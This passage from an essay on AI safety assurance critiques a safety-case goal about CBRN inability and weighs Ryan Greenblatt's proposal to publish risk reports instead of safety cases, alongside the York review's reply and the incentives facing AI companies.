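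Its closest claim to inability is the goal that steps taken before training limit the model's ability to produce CBRN content. Suppose, with invented figures, that an earlier model gave dangerous answers to 200 of 1,000 requests, and filtering the data cuts this by 90%. The goal is then true, but the new model still gives 20 dangerous answers, and one may be enough to cause harm. The drop could also come from refusals or poor prompts rather than lost ability. An inability argument needs a limit on what the model can still do, and a percentage improvement doesn't provide one.

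This goal also rests directly on its evidence with no strategy in between, which Feakins and colleagues criticised in the hacking template. GSN permits this, and the gap is smaller here because the goal is much more modest than "no risk". Still, the argument omits the important side-claim that fewer dangerous outputs in a test mean less ability to help an attacker. People who know the assurance literature very well left it out of an illustration meant to set a good example, which suggests that expertise in the notation isn't enough to prevent such omissions.

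### Risk reports instead of safety cases

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes an objection close to Leveson's. He expects that asking researchers to write a safety case would damage their thinking, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He thinks the effect would be worse at an AI company, because it would very likely proceed even without a good safety case and would want the document to make the company look as good as possible.

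He proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report would collect all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and dangers there isn't enough evidence to rule out. It would present the strongest arguments on both sides but wouldn't have to conclude how large the risk is. Outsiders with no financial interest in the company would review the report and anything the company removed before publication, and ideally they would write the report themselves.

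The main counterargument, which Greenblatt takes seriously, is that a company that only has to report evidence can avoid looking for bad news and truthfully say that it found none. If the company instead has to argue for safety and can't, the natural conclusion is that it should stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that a poor safety case would provoke strong action from anyone. He would still like developers to try writing a safety case, include it in the risk report for others to criticise, and admit when they can no longer make a convincing one.

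The York review gives a harsher version of his view. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases are not useful because developers should collect evidence instead. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that he is describing "paper safety", the bureaucratic kind of safety case that their own field has long criticised. The two sides agree more on this point than the York review suggests.

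The reply doesn't address his point about incentives. A British nuclear operator's licence requires an adequate safety case, so an honest failure to produce one has consequences. If an AI company can release its model with or without an adequate case, its researchers have little reason to write one that might fail, and good engineering practice won't give them one. The disagreement therefore depends less on the safety case's format than on whether someone outside the company can act on it.

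No experiment has tested whether people who write risk reports think more clearly than people who write safety cases. Greenblatt himself expects that a company could still press the people who write its risk report to play down their concerns. Risk reports can also have gaps. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, which is 104 pages long, criticizes the report for omitting some kinds of catastrophic risk. It proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a reason for each omission. Such a section would serve the same purpose as a completeness claim, and a hostile reader could start by challenging it.
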